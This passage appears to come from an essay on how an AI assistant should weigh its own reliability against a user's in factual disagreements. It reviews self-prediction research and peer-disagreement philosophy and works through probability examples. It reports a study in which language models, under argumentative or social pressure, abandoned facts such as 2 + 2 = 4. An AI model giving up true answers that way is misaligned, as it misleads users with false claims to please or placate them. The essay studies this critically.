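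Some factual disputes have no established answer to check against, such as whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s, one of Elga's examples. An assistant's record on settled questions is some evidence of how well it judges such claims, but nobody can check how strong that evidence is.

### Whether a model is the best judge of its own mistakes

A model's own estimate would still be useful if the model had private information about whether its answers were right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two models of similar size, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to predict their own and each other's successes on MMLU questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. The paper therefore repeated the test with the answers hidden. Llama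 then predicted its own successes with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

Xiao and colleagues found that a much smaller model trained on graded past answers could predict larger models' correctness better than the larger models' own confidence did. They trained Qwen3 8B on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC for predicting Llama 3 70B's successes was 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. It also gave better calibrated estimates for Qwen3 32B, whose answers were not in its training data, with an ECE of 0.029 against 0.073 for that model's own confidence. The smaller model had an advantage in these comparisons because the larger models' own confidence was not trained on graded answers, but developers can provide that advantage in practice too. Its predictions carried over well to new models and less well to new sets of questions, though recalibrating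 on 5% of a new set removed much of the difference.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar result using a simpler method. Twenty models each said whether they would get each question right. The average of their replies predicted a given model's success better than the model's own estimate did, except in one case where the two were nearly identical.

There is some evidence that models have private knowledge of their own accuracy on factual questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own internal activity as it read the question or another model's. On complete sets of questions, the other model's activity usually worked about as well, possibly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, as they did on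 about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, the model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which they link to the retrieval of memories, but no advantage on maths.

The river question depends on recall, so the assistant may have a little private information about it. But Ashuach and colleagues measured internal activity in three small models, and a model's stated confidence may not reflect the private information it has.

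Results are more mixed when models predict what they will do instead of whether they will be right. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did this better than a second model trained on the same data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in a similar test of Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found the advantage in only one pair of models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted the models' behaviour better than they did when both had the same record of past behaviour, with a correlation of 0.28 between prediction and behaviour against 0.19.

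By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their answers with explanations from other models that had given the same answers. The models' own explanations better predicted their behavior, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but it has little bearing on disputes, because a model can know that it will answer A without knowing whether A is longer.

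An assistant therefore has little reason to prefer its own estimate of p to a good outside one. Asking other models only partly removes the circularity, though. If they all learned the same wrong length for river B, they will agree on it with high confidence, and only an answer key will reveal the error.

### Doubting everything at once

An assistant could also take the circularity too seriously, and give up its answers whenever anyone points out that it can't prove its own reliability without relying on itself. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that language models can be led to do nearly this. They challenged models on five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4, using a script of 20 challenges that contained no evidence against any of the facts. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February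 2026.

Sokol and colleagues got every model to endorse the false claim or suspend judgement. Some of the older ones gave in to appeals to friendship, such as the idea that partners need shared beliefs. Some of the newer ones resisted these appeals but gave in to arguments about their epistemic standing. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, then applied this to the fact in question, and finally withdrew the fact. None of them gave the obvious response of keeping the fact while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument.

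The results don't show how often this would happen. A model counted as giving way at some point in the script if it did so in one of five runs, and suspending judgement counted the same as declaring the Earth flat. Sokol and colleagues didn't try the script on people, and some of the models may just have been playing along.

The models' reasoning was still poor. Anyone can tell an assistant that all its beliefs come from training data, and this is true whether its answer is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule the remark is no evidence about the answer. The pilot's case is different because ground control supplied an error rate. An assistant has reason to lower its confidence when it has evidence that it is unreliable, but not when it merely lacks independent proof that it is reliable.

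### How firmly to hold an estimate

An assistant may have thousands of its own graded answers and almost no information about a new user. Even if it rates both itself and the user as 90% reliable, its estimate of itself is much firmer. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that this difference should affect how far people conciliate. He measures an estimate's resilience by how well it would stand up to new evidence. Net resilience is his term for the gap in resilience between one's estimate of oneself and one's estimate of the other person.

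Worsnip illustrates the idea with two disputes. In the first, a version of the restaurant bill, he knows his friend's record well, so his net resilience is low and he should become much less confident. In the second, he meets David, a stranger, at a philosophy conference and at first assumes they are about equally reliable. David then says that disguised lizards run the world's major governments. Worsnip has almost no evidence for his estimate of David's reliability, so he should lower that estimate and keep his own view about the lizards.

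White had already argued that resilience can't play this role in a single dispute. In an example of his that Worsnip adapts, you know that you are right 90% of the time, while the other person is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, and you have no idea which. If errors are independent and each question has two options, 1,000 questions with each kind of person would give:

| Other person's accuracy | Disagreements | You are right | They are right |
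|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 220 | 135 | 85 |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 95 |
| All | 540 | 270 | 270 |

You are right in exactly half of the disagreements, just as you would be with someone you knew to be right 90% of the time. This holds whenever the uncertainty about p is independent of the uncertainty about u, because then

average of p(1 − u) = (average p) × (1 − average u)

and the same goes for (1 − p)u. Only the averages matter, so the width of the range around them has no effect. If the two uncertainties have a common source, such as the difficulty of the question, the result can change. Suppose p is 0.95 on easy questions and 0.65 on hard ones, u is 0.85 and 0.55, and the two kinds are equally common. The assistant's credence after a disagreement is then 0.65, while the averages alone would give 0.63.

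Worsnip replies that the disagreement is evidence that the other person is less reliable than you thought, so you should use the lower estimate. He is right that the estimate should fall, because the least accurate person accounts for 220 of the 540 disagreements, which brings the average down from 0.900 to 0.893. But putting 0.893 into the disagreement formula gives you a 52% chance of being right, and the table shows that the correct figure is 50%. The lower estimate already reflects the disagreement, so using it in the formula counts the disagreement twice.

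The lizard case doesn't need resilience either. The relevant average is how often people are right when they sincerely claim that lizards run the world, and nobody would put that near 50%.

Resilience does matter over many disputes. The assistant in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, according to its graded answers. Half of its users are right 90% of the time and half guess, so its credence that it is right in a first dispute is 0.63. If it disagrees with one user on five questions in a row, that user is much more likely to be guessing, and the assistant's credence in a sixth dispute should be 0.79. With a user whose long record shows an accuracy of 70%, its credence would be 0.63 in every dispute.

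The assistant's 80% comes from an answer key, so this isn't bootstrapping. It does show a limit to Elga's argument. Worsnip points out that disagreements can't favour either party if both estimates are equally high and firm, but can if one is firmer.

The assistant must also count agreements, which raise its estimate of the user. If the same user had independently reached the assistant's answer on twenty other questions, they would almost certainly be the 90% kind, and in the next dispute the assistant's credence in its own answer should be only 0.32. Assistants are likely to miss this evidence, because users who agree with an answer seldom say so. An assistant that learned only from objections would underestimate its users.

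### Four ways to respond

One policy is to conciliate only when both estimates rest on independent grounds, such as graded answers or a user's checked record. This rules out bootstrapping and the Quick Argument. But an assistant rarely has such grounds for a new user. If it then refuses to give way, it treats every new user as if they were guessing, which is also an estimate without independent grounds. Requiring independent grounds is reasonable for p, which developers can measure, but too strict as a condition for listening to users at all.

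Another option is to treat the user as a peer by default. This needs no data, and it stops the assistant from convincing itself that it is more reliable than the user. The main objection is that real peers are hard to identify. Worsnip, citing a detailed discussion by King, observes that people will not often think someone else exactly as reliable as themselves, and that two people may rarely share the same evidence. He also distinguishes giving two people the same reliability estimate from being confident that they are equally reliable. A default can justify only the equal estimate.

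Treating users as peers also loses correct answers when the assistant is the better judge. In the example that produced the 380 disputes counted earlier, the assistant was right 80% of the time overall and its users 70%. The assistant got 240 of those disputes right by keeping its answers. It would have got about 190 right if it had treated each dispute as a tie and picked an answer at random.

Kelly's views suggest following the evidence itself. His earlier view favours whoever has read it correctly. On his later one, the Total Evidence View, other people's opinions also count, so someone who has read the evidence correctly may have to become less confident, but not necessarily all the way to 0.5. The attraction is that good reasoning gets some credit, whereas under J-calibrationism it gets none. The advice can also be practical for an assistant with a search tool. If it looks up both rivers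 in a good atlas, it may not need to know how reliable the user is.

Without an atlas, the assistant still can't tell whether it has read its evidence correctly. Christensen adds that even the Total Evidence View needs some independent assessment of the other person, since otherwise Alison could still use her proof to dismiss Ben. Kelly answers that deductive reasoning doesn't justify complete certainty even when nobody disagrees. Christensen responds that this may be because people know they make mistakes in logic, and accounting for that would also require an independent assessment.

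The remaining option is to use reliability figures that other people have measured. This avoids the circularity most directly, and the research on self-prediction suggests that the assistant would lose little by giving up its own estimate. The main objection is that a figure applies only to questions like those used to measure it. Developers could supply p and an average u for each topic, but the assistant would still have to decide which topic a dispute belonged to, and it could get that wrong too. Developers can at least test how often it does.
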